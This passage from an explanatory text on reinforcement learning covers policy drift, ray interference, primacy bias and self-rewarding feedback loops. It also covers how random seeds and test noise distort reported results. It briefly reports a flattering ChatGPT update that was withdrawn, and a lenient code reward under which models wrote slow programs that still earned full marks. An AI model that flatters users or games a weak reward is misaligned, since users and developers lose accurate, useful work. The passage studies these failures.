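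Suppose the policy happens to choose A. The update raises A's score by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and lowers B's by the same amount. The gap between them is now 0.5, and A's probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62. B would have earned the same reward, but the policy is now more likely to choose A again. If it does, A's probability rises to 0.71. If it chooses B, A's probability falls to 0.47.

The second choice moves the policy further when it goes against the trend. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives that the chosen action's score changes in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so rarer choices cause bigger updates. When the favored action has probability 0.62, the gap between the two actions' scores has a 62% chance of widening by 0.38 and a 38% chance of narrowing by 0.62. The average change is therefore zero, and the policy wanders at random.

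But the policy can stay near an extreme for a long time. If it chooses A with probability 0.99, it tries B about once in a hundred choices, and one try lowers the probability of A only to 0.97.

Subtracting a baseline of 1 stops the wandering, since every reward then counts as 0. The wandering continues if the rewards are noisy. For example, if each action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average is still 1, but after subtracting the baseline, the first choice of A counts as +1 or −1 and moves A's probability to 0.62 or 0.38. A larger batch would average out most of this noise.

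Adding a wrong action produces a drift that persists at any batch size. Suppose actions A and B give a reward of 1 and C gives 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. The baseline is the expected reward, 0.6. With a step size of 0.5, the average update raises A's score by 0.08 and B's by 0.04, and lowers C's by 0.12. A gains more than B only because the policy samples it more often. The ratio of A's probability to B's rises from 2 to 2.08 in one step and keeps growing as long as C has some probability.

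Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, demonstrated this drift with GRPO, the group-relative algorithm, on a toy problem with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and no KL penalty. When one correct output started out more probable than the other two, it came to dominate in all five runs, even if its initial lead was small. When all three started equal, every run still concentrated on one of them, but not always the same one. One output dominated in three runs, and each of the others in one. The probability of giving some correct output stayed high throughout, so the training score did not show the difference.

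Lochab and colleagues prove that if a change in conditions may disable some of the correct outputs, the safest policy spreads its probability evenly over all of them. If one of three correct outputs is disabled, this policy still succeeds two times in three, while a policy that produces only the disabled output fails every time.

In a language model, the competing outputs are different ways of solving a problem. If a method has probability p, it appears at least once among K answers sampled for a prompt with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When p is 1%, this is about 8% for K = 8 and 47% for K = 64. Most small groups therefore contain no example of the method, and its probability shrinks as other correct answers gain. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible once a method is this rare. This slightly overstates it, because the method can still turn up by chance, but a reward that treats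 all correct answers alike does not push the policy back towards it. When they added a term that favours underused correct answers, the chance that at least one of 64 answers was correct rose by up to 10 percentage points. The largest gain was on a set of competition problems, in tests of three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on five benchmarks.

### Getting stuck on a worse action

When one action really is better, the reward favors returning to it, but a policy can take very long to do so. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained policies to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0, using a baseline of −1. With that baseline, even the action with reward 0 counts as +1, so choosing it makes it more probable. They used *natural* policy gradient, a variant that keeps taking large steps when the policy is already nearly certain.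 They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended up on the worse action, from the smallest step size to the largest. The paper proves that such a run can go on choosing the worse action forever.

A more reasonable baseline than −1 can cause the same problem. With three actions that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient can lie below 0.7. Choosing the middle action then makes it more likely to be chosen again, and some runs settled on it. Raising the baseline by 0.5 led all 15 runs to the best action, while lowering it by 0.5 left some stuck on a worse one. Both changes produce exactly the same variance, so the direction of individual updates matters as well as their noise. The usual baseline, the expected return, also led every run to the best action, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023)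 shows that this baseline can guarantee that result for natural policy gradient.

Ordinary policy gradient recovers more reliably from early bad luck. Chung and colleagues prove that in the two-action problem it eventually finds the better action, though in their simulations it could choose the worse one almost every time for a long period. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes the escape from such a policy as exponentially slow in some cases. If a policy nearly always takes a mediocre action and occasionally tries a terrible one, the update lowers the terrible action's score and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Most of the increase goes to the mediocre action, so the best action falls further behind it. A modified update that gives more weight to surprising successes recovered faster in a digit-recognition task. Early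 bad luck is therefore often reversible in principle, but a training run may end before the policy recovers.

### Ray interference

Each example so far has involved a single situation. Most policies use one set of weights to handle many situations, so progress in one can hold back another. Schaul and colleagues call this *ray interference*, after a graph that reminded them of a ray fish. It occurs only when shared weights make the situations compete and the data come from the current policy.

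Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 is right in situation 1 and action 2 in situation 2. The policy has a weight for each situation plus a shared weight that favours one action in both. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly in the two situations. With a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂), the rates of improvement are

J₁: 2a² − ab

J₂: 2b² − ab

The term −ab comes from the shared weight. If the policy starts at J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1, then a is 0.25 and b is 0.09, so J₁ rises at a rate of about 0.10 while J₂ falls at about 0.006. As the policy gets worse at the situation it already handles badly, it samples fewer correct choices there.

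Once the policy has nearly mastered situation 1, learning almost stops. At J₁ = 0.99 and J₂ = 0.01, the total rate of improvement is about 0.0002, compared with 0.125 when both are at 0.5. On a graph of the score, the run looks finished, although the policy is still useless in situation 2.

In simulations that started from low scores, about 20% of the on-policy runs hit a plateau where the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less. More unequal starting points made a bad plateau more likely, so the random starting weights strongly affected which runs hit one. With eight situations, most runs learned the last few one at a time, and the plateaus grew exponentially longer.

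Removing either ingredient eliminated the severe plateaus. This happened when each situation had its own weights, and also when the learner chose its training actions uniformly at random or trained on correct answers from a teacher. The equations above assume an infinitely large batch, so sampling noise does not cause the plateau, although an unlucky start can lead a run into one.

These problems are very small, and Schaul and colleagues point out that many large reinforcement-learning systems show no plateaus. They suggest checking for the effect by tracking the parts of a task separately, or by retraining with separate networks or a fixed dataset. Averaging the learning curves of several runs tends to hide plateaus because the runs get stuck at different times.

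### The primacy bias and periodic resets

Early data can also make a network worse at learning from later data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines the *primacy bias* as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms the rest of training. The paper studies algorithms that use *experience replay*, in which the agent stores its past steps in a buffer and learns from random samples of them, so that it can use each step many times.

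In one extreme test of this reuse, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps, and the algorithm made 100,000 updates on those steps alone before continuing normally. The agent had not recovered even after nearly a million new steps. Nobody trains this way, but the experiment shows that later experience does not automatically repair early overfitting.

A second experiment makes it unlikely that agents fail only because they collect poor data. The researchers trained an agent with nine updates per step, which was enough to make it perform badly, and gave the data it had collected to a newly initialised copy. The copy learned quickly and came close to the best possible score, so the data were good enough, but the first agent's network had lost the ability to learn from them. In another task, a failing agent reached the goal in about 2% of its trajectories but learned nothing from those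 successes.

The remedy is to keep the buffer but reset the network's last layers to random values at regular intervals, or the whole network if it is small. Scores drop after each reset and usually recover within a few thousand steps.

| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
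| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

Each score is an average of the middle half of the results, with its 95% confidence interval in brackets. The intervals for SAC overlap, so that gain is less certain than the other two. Resets helped most where the algorithm reused its data most heavily, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. Resets brought no major benefit on a task the agent already learned reliably.

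Resets worked even when the new weights came from the same seed as the old ones, which suggests that unlucky starting weights were not the cause. Emptying the buffer at each reset did serious harm. A reset therefore helps when the agent has collected useful experience but can no longer learn from it, and helps much less if the agent has never found a good action. None of these experiments involved a language model or a learned reward. PPO as normally used for RLHF also discards its data after a few updates, so it is unclear how much of the effect carries over to RLHF.

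### Human ratings that depend on the learner

In all these examples, the average reward for an action didn't depend on what the learner had done before. Human trainers don't always give rewards this way. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain cells. After each step, the trainer rated the dog on a scale from −50 to 50.

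The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. In the first two rounds it acted badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group, and in the third round it always took the same acceptable but slow route. The ratings for the first step of that third round were:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

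So people who had seen a bad dog praised the same step that people who had seen a better dog criticized. Individual ratings varied widely, but the difference between the first group and each of the others was statistically clear.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is a sensible way to teach, and that such ratings resemble the advantages in a policy-gradient update. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The middle action is about 1 point better than usual for a learner that nearly always takes the worst action, but 1 point worse than usual for one that has mastered the best. Its rating turns negative once the learner averages more than 2 points, so the ratings keep pushing the learner towards better actions.

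Trainers praise a skill less once they see it is established, and an algorithm that treats the rating of an action as fixed can respond by unlearning the skill. The paper's own algorithm, COACH, uses each rating directly as an advantage. With it, a small wheeled robot learned five behaviours.

Standard RLHF avoids part of this problem because annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, so a general rise in their standards affects both answers equally. But if people's idea of a good answer changes as they get used to a model, a reward model fitted to last year's comparisons still reflects last year's preferences. User ratings of single answers are more vulnerable to changing standards, and they were among the signals behind the overly flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

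### Models that score their own answers

The loop is most direct when the policy supplies its own reward. Developers have an incentive to try this because it removes the need for labelled answers. In a common version, the model answers a question several times and the majority answer is treated as correct. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) analyses what happens when the majority is wrong.

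Suppose a model answers a maths question 16 times. Ten answers say 42, four say 36, which is correct, and two say something else. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to the ten wrong answers and 0 to the rest, including the four correct ones, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. GRPO then assigns the answer 42 an advantage of about +0.8 and the correct answer −1.3, so the next set of samples will probably contain an even larger majority for 42. The error is more likely to persist when the model is confident, because if the votes were spread more evenly, the wrong answer might lose its majority by chance.

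If the majority is right, the same mechanism speeds up learning. Tan and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model by adjusting how closely the rewards followed the model's own votes. Following the votes more closely strengthened the useful updates where the majority was right and the harmful ones where it was wrong. They also found that rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones.

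They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 maths problems with several sources of reward and tested it on six sets of competition problems.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one of 8 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Known correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of the votes each answer received | 27.1% | 31.6% |
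| The model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Two models voting together | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Majority voting raised average accuracy, but the model became less likely than before training to find the right answer at least once in eight attempts. This fits the idea that training reinforced the answers the model already tended to give and suppressed the rest. The last row shows Tan and colleagues' remedy, which pools the votes of two separately trained models and gives a smaller reward when they disagree. It worked nearly as well as training with known answers, though pooling votes won't reveal a mistake that both models share.

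### When on-policy data correct mistakes

An advantage of on-policy data is that they show the learner the consequences of its own errors. A robot trained only on recordings of perfect runs through a maze never sees what to do after a wrong turn, but one that learns from its own attempts will take wrong turns and can learn to recover from them.

The same applies to errors in a reward model. In the earlier example with three answers, the worthless answer C won its only comparison with the better answer A by luck, so the policy always gave C. Suppose annotators now compare the policy's current answers with A. Because the policy exploits the error, every new comparison tests C, the answer with the inflated score. C loses about 73% of the time, so a hundred comparisons would almost certainly correct its score.

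This works only if someone collects new judgements. When the reward model stays frozen, the policy keeps giving C and receiving the same inflated reward for it.

It also works much better for actions that the policy overrates than for those it underrates. When the policy takes an overrated action, the disappointing result corrects its estimate, but it avoids underrated actions and so gets no results from them. If A had been unlucky in the early comparisons, the policy might have stopped giving it, and new comparisons among the policy's own answers would then provide no information about A.

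Feedback therefore corrects a mistake if the reward does not depend on the policy's confidence, the policy still sometimes tries a better action, and the network can still learn from the result. It amplifies the mistake if the reward rises with the policy's confidence, or if better actions have become too rare to appear in a batch. If several actions earn the same correct reward, feedback does neither, and the choice between them depends on chance and on which one was more likely early in training.

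### What the usual remedies change

Experience replay reduces the correlation between the steps in a batch. A batch of 32 steps drawn at random from thousands of trajectories carries far more information than 32 consecutive steps from one. Replay also reuses data from earlier policies, which weakens the link between the current policy and its training data. But the oldest steps stay in the buffer longest and get reused most, and this heavy reuse caused the primacy bias in the experiments by Nikishin and colleagues. Repeated updates on the same batch in PPO have a similar limit, since they extract more from the data without adding any.

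Larger batches reduce the part of the drift that comes from luck, if they contain more trajectories and not just longer ones. Sampling more answers per prompt also makes rare methods more likely to appear. Neither change removes systematic effects, such as the advantage of A over B in the three-action example or the plateaus of ray interference. Taking some actions at random does address those cases. Chung and colleagues prove that even natural policy gradient reaches the best action if every action keeps a sufficient minimum chance of selection and the algorithm corrects for the changed probabilities. This is practical with a handful of actions, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step, and even a small share of uniformly random tokens would ruin most answers.

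Resets repair a network that has stopped learning, but they don't change the data or the reward. An agent with a faulty docking sensor would therefore relearn the same trick from its replay buffer.

Unlike a baseline, the KL penalty pulls the policy back after random drift. At the optimum of the penalised objective, two answers with the same reward keep the proportions they had in the reference model. The pull towards those proportions is weak, though. In the two-action example with β = 0.05, when a policy has drifted from 0.50 to 0.62, the penalty corrects the gap between the scores by 0.006 on average, while a single random choice changes the gap by 0.38 or 0.62. The correction is always towards the reference proportions, so it can add up over many updates.

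How well the penalty works also depends on the reference model. The self-rewarding runs of Tan and colleagues used a small penalty (β = 0.001) and still reinforced their errors. A larger penalty would have slowed the change, but a model that already gave the wrong answer most of the time would have stayed close to that answer.

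## Repeated runs: how much of a result is the random seed

The most direct way to find out whether a policy resulted from luck is to repeat the training with different random seeds, keeping the algorithm, task, reward, settings and code fixed, and compare the finished policies. In the corridor with the lesser prize, some seeds would lead to a return of 2 and others to 8. The share of seeds that reach 8 measures how reliable the training method is, which a single run can't show.

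### Ten runs of one algorithm

An experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) made seeds a standard worry in the field. Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah ten times with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, a common check on whether two averages differ, gave a p-value of 0.0016, meaning that a gap this large should almost never arise by chance.

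There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, though, and in almost any set of runs a few of those splits will give strikingly different averages. So the experiment shows that a five-run average can mislead, but not how often it does.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives a similar example, in which two algorithms that perform equally well appeared to differ. With five seeds each on HalfCheetah, a comparison gave a p-value of 0.031, below the customary threshold of 0.05, and the bootstrap put the first algorithm's advantage between 259 and 1,564 points of return. The calculations were correct, but a test with a 5% threshold finds a difference between equally good algorithms about once in 20 comparisons. A paper that makes 20 such comparisons independently has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Colas and colleagues mention dividing the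 threshold by the number of comparisons as a remedy.

With only a few runs, the bootstrap can miss rare failures. It repeatedly draws five scores from the five observed, allowing repeats, and measures how much the average varies, so it can't include an outcome that none of the five runs had. If each run has a 10% chance of collapsing, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of five runs collapses, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. In the two-action problem of Chung and colleagues, where 5% of runs got stuck at the smallest step size, five runs would have missed this failure 77% of the time.

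The spread between seeds also depends on the task. When Henderson and colleagues tested PPO, its average on HalfCheetah was 3,043, with a 95% interval from 1,920 to 4,165, or about 37% either side of the average. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO's average was 2,715, with an interval from 2,589 to 2,847, or about 5% either side.

In that paper, differences in code and settings changed results more than seeds did. Three published implementations of TRPO, with the same network size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. Giving PPO a larger policy network cut its average on Hopper from 2,790 to 61. A seed study holds the code and settings fixed, so its error bars don't include these differences.

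### The best of ten

Henderson and colleagues complained that some papers picked their best few runs and reported only those. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a recipe's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of n runs then has an expected score of

100 + 10 · e(n)

where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. For ten runs e(n) is 1.54, so the best run should score about 115. With three runs it should score about 108, and with a hundred about 125.

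A developer who runs a useless modification ten times and compares the best result with a typical run of the old recipe will therefore see an improvement of about 15 points. Reporting an average of selected runs is not much better. The top five of the ten runs should average about 107 and the bottom five about 93, even though all ten use the same recipe.

This kind of selection can happen without dishonesty. Anyone who restarts a disappointing run, or keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the highest test score, has chosen the best of several random outcomes.

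### How many seeds a comparison needs

Averaging more runs makes a comparison more precise, but slowly. If scores have a standard deviation of σ from seed to seed, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). At the 5% level, a test reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 of these units. To pass that mark in 80% of experiments, the true gap Δ has to be larger by another 0.84 units. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 · σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

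n = 2σ² · (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

where n is the number of seeds for each of the two recipes.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to language models trained with verifiable rewards on one or a few GPUs. Verma puts the standard deviation between runs at about 5 percentage points. At that level of variation, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per recipe, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

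Few developers train a language model 198 times, 99 for each recipe, to check a 2-point gain. At Verma's level of noise, two single runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 5 points nearly half the time. With five seeds per recipe, an experiment would reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With five seeds per recipe and a standard deviation of 5 points, an observed gap must exceed 6 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, any significant result in the right direction overstates it at least threefold.

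The σ in the formula has to come from separate training runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty from a small test, because neither measures how much a new seed would change the result. Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. In one of the book's comparisons, a version of the model with its weights stored in 4 bits had about a third of the seed-to-seed spread of the usual 16-bit version, so it needed about 7 seeds instead of 56.

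Verma had earlier claimed, from a single seed, that the 4-bit model matched the quality of the 16-bit one. The seed calculation did not support that claim, and the book retracts it. A second claim, that training on grade-school maths levels off around step 50, held up, and a third, that full fine-tuning harms a model's performance in its reasoning mode, came out stronger. The book is one practitioner's record of a limited set of models, so the 5-point figure may not hold for other models.

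### Chance in the test

Language models add a source of randomness separate from training. They sample their answers, so the same trained model gets a different score each time it is run on the same test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this variation in nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each model on the same maths tests 20 times, changing only the evaluation seed.

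Scores on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME competition varied by up to 15 percentage points, and scores on the 40 questions of the 2023 AMC by up to 13. The paper calls figures of this size standard deviations. But if the answers are sampled independently, the standard deviation of a 30-question score can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, so the largest figures are more plausibly the difference between the best and worst attempts. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so a couple of lucky answers can change how models rank.

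Changing the *temperature*, which sets how random the sampling is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on a different computer cluster moved them by up to 8. Verma describes an even larger effect of test settings. A trained 14-billion-parameter model beat its starting model by 16.7 points when both always picked the most likely next token, but lost by 23.6 points, averaged over four seeds, when both were allowed to reason at length first.

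Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several small models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning, and found that most of the gains fell within the starting model's random variation in score. All of these models started from one that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. Reinforcement learning gave clearer improvements on less polished starting models. The tests date from early 2025 and cover small models, so they are evidence about how people measured progress rather than about what reinforcement learning can achieve today.

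The paper recommends averaging at least ten evaluation runs on tests this small. Averaging removes most of the random variation from sampling answers, but the test still has only 30 questions, and the model might score higher or lower on a different 30. For a model that gets about half its answers right, Verma gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 points with 36 questions, 4.4 points with 500 and 3.1 points with 1,000.

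Verma's own search agent shows how this affects the choice between checkpoints. One checkpoint scored 66.7% and 41.7% on two question-answering tests of about 36 questions each, but 55.6% and 35.0% when each test had 500 questions. A drop was likely because the checkpoint had been selected for its high score, just as the best of ten runs is likely to score lower when repeated. Even with 500 questions, two separate evaluations of the agent's best version gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma doesn't explain the discrepancy.

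### Why some language-model runs agree so closely

Developers have to repeat the training to find out what another run would have produced, because testing one model 20 times doesn't show this. The few who have repeated it at scale report much smaller differences than Verma's.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve programming problems, using three seeds for each of three versions of the reward. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for those with 7 billion. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to fix software and work in a computer terminal, and reported a variation of 2.0 points between repeated runs.

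| Study | What differed between repeats | Model size | Test | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | sampled test answers | 1.5 and 7 billion | 30–40 maths questions | up to 15 points |
| Verma | training run | various | various | about 5 points (standard deviation) |
| Raoof and colleagues | training run | 8 billion | 289 agent tasks | 2.0 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | training seed | 7 billion | programming problems | 0.7–1.0 points (standard deviation) |
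| Zheng and colleagues | training seed | 32 billion | programming problems | up to 0.5 points (standard deviation) |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. Scores vary with both training and testing, and when the two sources of noise are independent, their variances add. Suppose a recipe's true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, and one pass through a small test adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The measured spread between training runs is then √(1 + 25), or 5.1 points, nearly all of it from the test. Averaging ten passes reduces the spread to 1.9 points. Zheng and colleagues took ten answers per problem, and Raoof and colleagues tried every task three times, which would make their scores vary less between runs than scores from a single pass through a short test.

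Starting weights also affect how much results vary between seeds. A control policy such as the HalfCheetah runner usually begins as a random network, so its starting weights differ with each seed. Language-model runs begin from the same trained model, so the seed affects only the order of the prompts and the sampled answers. Zheng and colleagues also sampled 16 answers per prompt and used a very low learning rate, which limits how much any one batch can change the policy.

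They attribute the wider spread at 7 billion parameters to small models being more sensitive. This is plausible, but their two sizes come from different model families, so the models differed in more than size. Three seeds also give a very rough estimate of a standard deviation. If three runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 0.3 to 3.1 points.

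The task may matter most when it allows a run to collapse. Suppose nine runs score 50% and one collapses to 34%. The standard deviation is then about 5 points, the same as Verma's, although nine of the ten scores are identical. A handful of seeds would probably show no variation. The failure rate is more informative than the average here, and the seed-count formula does not apply well because it assumes something like a bell curve.

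How many runs a developer needs depends heavily on which of these standard deviations is right. One of the 32-billion-parameter runs used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, or about 11,000 GPU-hours. If the standard deviation is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 32 runs, or about 360,000 GPU-hours. If it is 0.5, the formula gives one run per recipe even for a 2-point gain. But the 0.5 is itself uncertain, so relying on a single run per recipe would be unwise.

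A reported spread is also easy to misapply. Raoof and colleagues trained their agent once on each of eight data sources, and average scores ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%. They compare this 7.6-point range with the 2.0-point difference between repeated runs. But a range over eight runs is usually wider than a difference between two. If two runs on the same source typically differ by 2 points, we should expect eight runs on equally good sources to span about 5. The best source, programming exercises rewritten as single functions, scored 4.3 points above the next and is probably better. The other seven lie within 3.3 points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

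### Testing one finished policy

Repeating a training run is expensive, and it tests the training recipe. Someone about to deploy a particular policy also wants to know how dependable that policy is, and can find out some of this without training again.

The test that takes the least compute is to run the policy many times with its weights fixed and look at the distribution of returns. Two walking robots may both average 100 even though one gets 100 on every attempt and the other gets 125 on four attempts out of five and falls over at the start of the fifth. The average doesn't show the falls, and a test with only a few runs may miss them too.

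A single seed is enough to measure some properties of a finished system. Verma used one seed to measure the efficiency of a technique that speeds up text generation, and used the variation between prompts and between temperature settings to bound the error at about 2 percentage points. The same approach can't establish that a training method improves accuracy, because any number of prompts would still test only one outcome of the training.

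A more demanding test changes the weights slightly. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) did this for simulated robots in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*. They studied the *return landscape*, the function that maps a policy's weights to its return. They took a saved policy, made one more training update and measured the new return, then repeated this from the same saved policy with other batches of data. This gave them, for each saved policy, a distribution of returns after one more update.

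Popular algorithms often passed through what Rahn and colleagues call noisy neighbourhoods, where one update could leave the return almost unchanged or ruin it. Policies with similar average returns could differ greatly in how often a single update made them fail. A good final score can therefore depend on the exact step at which training stopped. Rahn and colleagues also found simple paths through weight space from fragile policies to more stable ones, and built a procedure to follow these paths. *Moments Matter* (2026) continues this work by using return distributions to stabilise the training itself.

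Small changes in the weights can have such large effects because errors accumulate over an attempt. Suppose a robot has to make 1,000 correct moves in a row. If its error rate per move rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, its accuracy per move falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but its success rate falls from 90% to 37%.

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in policies that learned by imitating an expert. These policies train on a fixed set of recorded actions, so their own behaviour doesn't affect their training data. Their error on the expert's actions hardly changed from one update to the next, yet their return swung sharply. The cause was noise from training on small random batches, and averaging the weights over many recent updates removed most of the swings.

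The choice of algorithm affects how much noise a policy's weights can tolerate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured this on classic control problems and small grid worlds. For each policy that had solved its task, the researchers made 64 copies with random noise added to the weights, and increased the noise until half the copies could no longer do the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated between 2.2 and 5.7 times as much noise as policies trained with PPO, depending on the definition of failure. Evolution strategies try out randomly altered copies of a policy and move towards the ones that score well. They therefore favour policies whose altered copies also score well, which PPO doesn't do directly.

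The comparison counts only solved tasks, which excluded 27% of the PPO policies in the last five tasks. If the excluded policies were also more fragile than the rest, the ratios understate the gap between the methods.

Fragile weights need not be a problem if they stay fixed, since nobody adds random noise to a policy in use. They become a problem when developers continue training, average several checkpoints, or round the weights so the model takes less computing power to run. A policy can also withstand random noise in its weights and still have learned the wrong thing. For example, "always go right" is such a simple rule that a small change to the policy's weights would hardly affect it.

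### Runs that agree on the wrong thing

Agreement between seeds has the same limitation. With the dock always in cell 5, the spread between seeds is close to zero because nearly all of them lead to the same flawed policy. In RLHF, repeated runs often use the same reward model, so its mistakes affect all of them.

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues contains a real example. The lenient version of their reward checked each program only on inputs shorter than 1,000 characters, so a slow program could earn full marks. The strict version used all the tests. The researchers then evaluated every model on the full set of tests, again with three seeds for each reward:

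| Result at 32 billion parameters | Lenient reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |
| Hard problems: program too slow or used too much memory | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Hard problems: wrong answer or crash | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

All three lenient runs produced far more programs that broke the time or memory limits than the strict runs did. The repeated runs showed that the reward, not the seed, was responsible. But a team that had trained only with the lenient reward would have seen three runs with closely matching results, and could have discovered the slow programs only by testing on larger inputs.

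The table also shows why comparing total scores isn't enough. The models solved almost the same share of problems under both rewards but failed quite differently under each.

Avery, Kenney and colleagues (2022) propose comparing the policies' actions directly. In *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, they define *interventional robustness* as the degree to which separately trained agents take similar actions when an experimenter alters their situation. In a driving game, one could remove a car from the screen and see whether all the agents respond in the same way. They tested eight algorithms on three Atari games and found that agents with similarly high returns could still respond differently to the same altered scene.

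If the agents behave differently in the altered scene, at least some of them have learned something that depends on chance, and the scene shows where. Agreement doesn't establish that they are right, since they may all have learned the same flawed behavior.

### Better, or only luckier

When one run stands out, a developer can check whether to keep it by scoring it again on a different set of test examples from the one used to choose it. Its lead should hold on the new examples if the run is really better, and disappear if the first set just happened to suit it.

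Keller Jordan (2023) applied this check to image classifiers in *Calibrated Chaos*. He trained a very large number of networks that differed only in their seeds, and split the test images into two halves. Among fully trained networks, a high score on one half hardly predicted the score on the other. Some seeds looked clearly better on the full test set because of the particular images their networks happened to get right, but the networks were almost equally good at classifying images in general.

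In reinforcement learning, unlike with the image classifiers, a lucky seed can produce a better policy. A robot whose seed led it to the dock instead of the lesser prize will keep earning 8 on every new attempt. Most real cases probably lie between the robot and the image classifiers.

In the earlier example, ten runs had a mean score of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose that the policies' true quality has a standard deviation of 8 and measurement noise has one of 6, which combine to give 10 because variances add (64 + 36 = 100). The best run is expected to score about 115. Only 64% of the variance reflects real differences between the policies, so the true quality of the best run's policy is about 110 on average, and a fresh test of it should give about the same score. A policy trained with a new seed has an expected score of 100.

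A company that deploys this one policy can reasonably expect 110 if it uses the policy under the test conditions. Another team that adopts the recipe should expect 100. A paper reporting its best run would print 115, which is too high an estimate for either the policy or the recipe.

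## Held-out environments: which policies survive a change of conditions

Testers also use held-out environments, because new seeds cannot reveal a flaw that nearly every run shares. They choose environments that differ from training in ways that would make the intended policy and a suspected shortcut act differently.

How the test environment differs from the training environment matters. In the corridor, the robot starts in cell 3 and trains with the dock in cell 5. Moving the dock to cell 4 doesn't distinguish the two policies, because a robot that always goes right still finds it. Moving it to cell 1 separates them completely. If testers put the dock at random in one of the four cells where the robot doesn't start, "always go right" succeeds half the time. So a score of 50% is no evidence that the robot has learned anything about docks, although someone who expected a bad policy to score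 zero might mistake it for partial success.

A good test also changes little else. If the testers move the dock and wet the floor at the same time, they can't tell which change caused a failure.

### New levels of the same game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, the platform game that Bertran and colleagues also used, for this kind of test. A program generates the levels, each with obstacles and monsters between the start on the far left and the coin on the far right. The researchers trained agents with PPO on between 100 levels and an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. They used five seeds, with a fresh training set for each, and compared a small image-processing network with a deeper one. The figures are percentages of levels solved:

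| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
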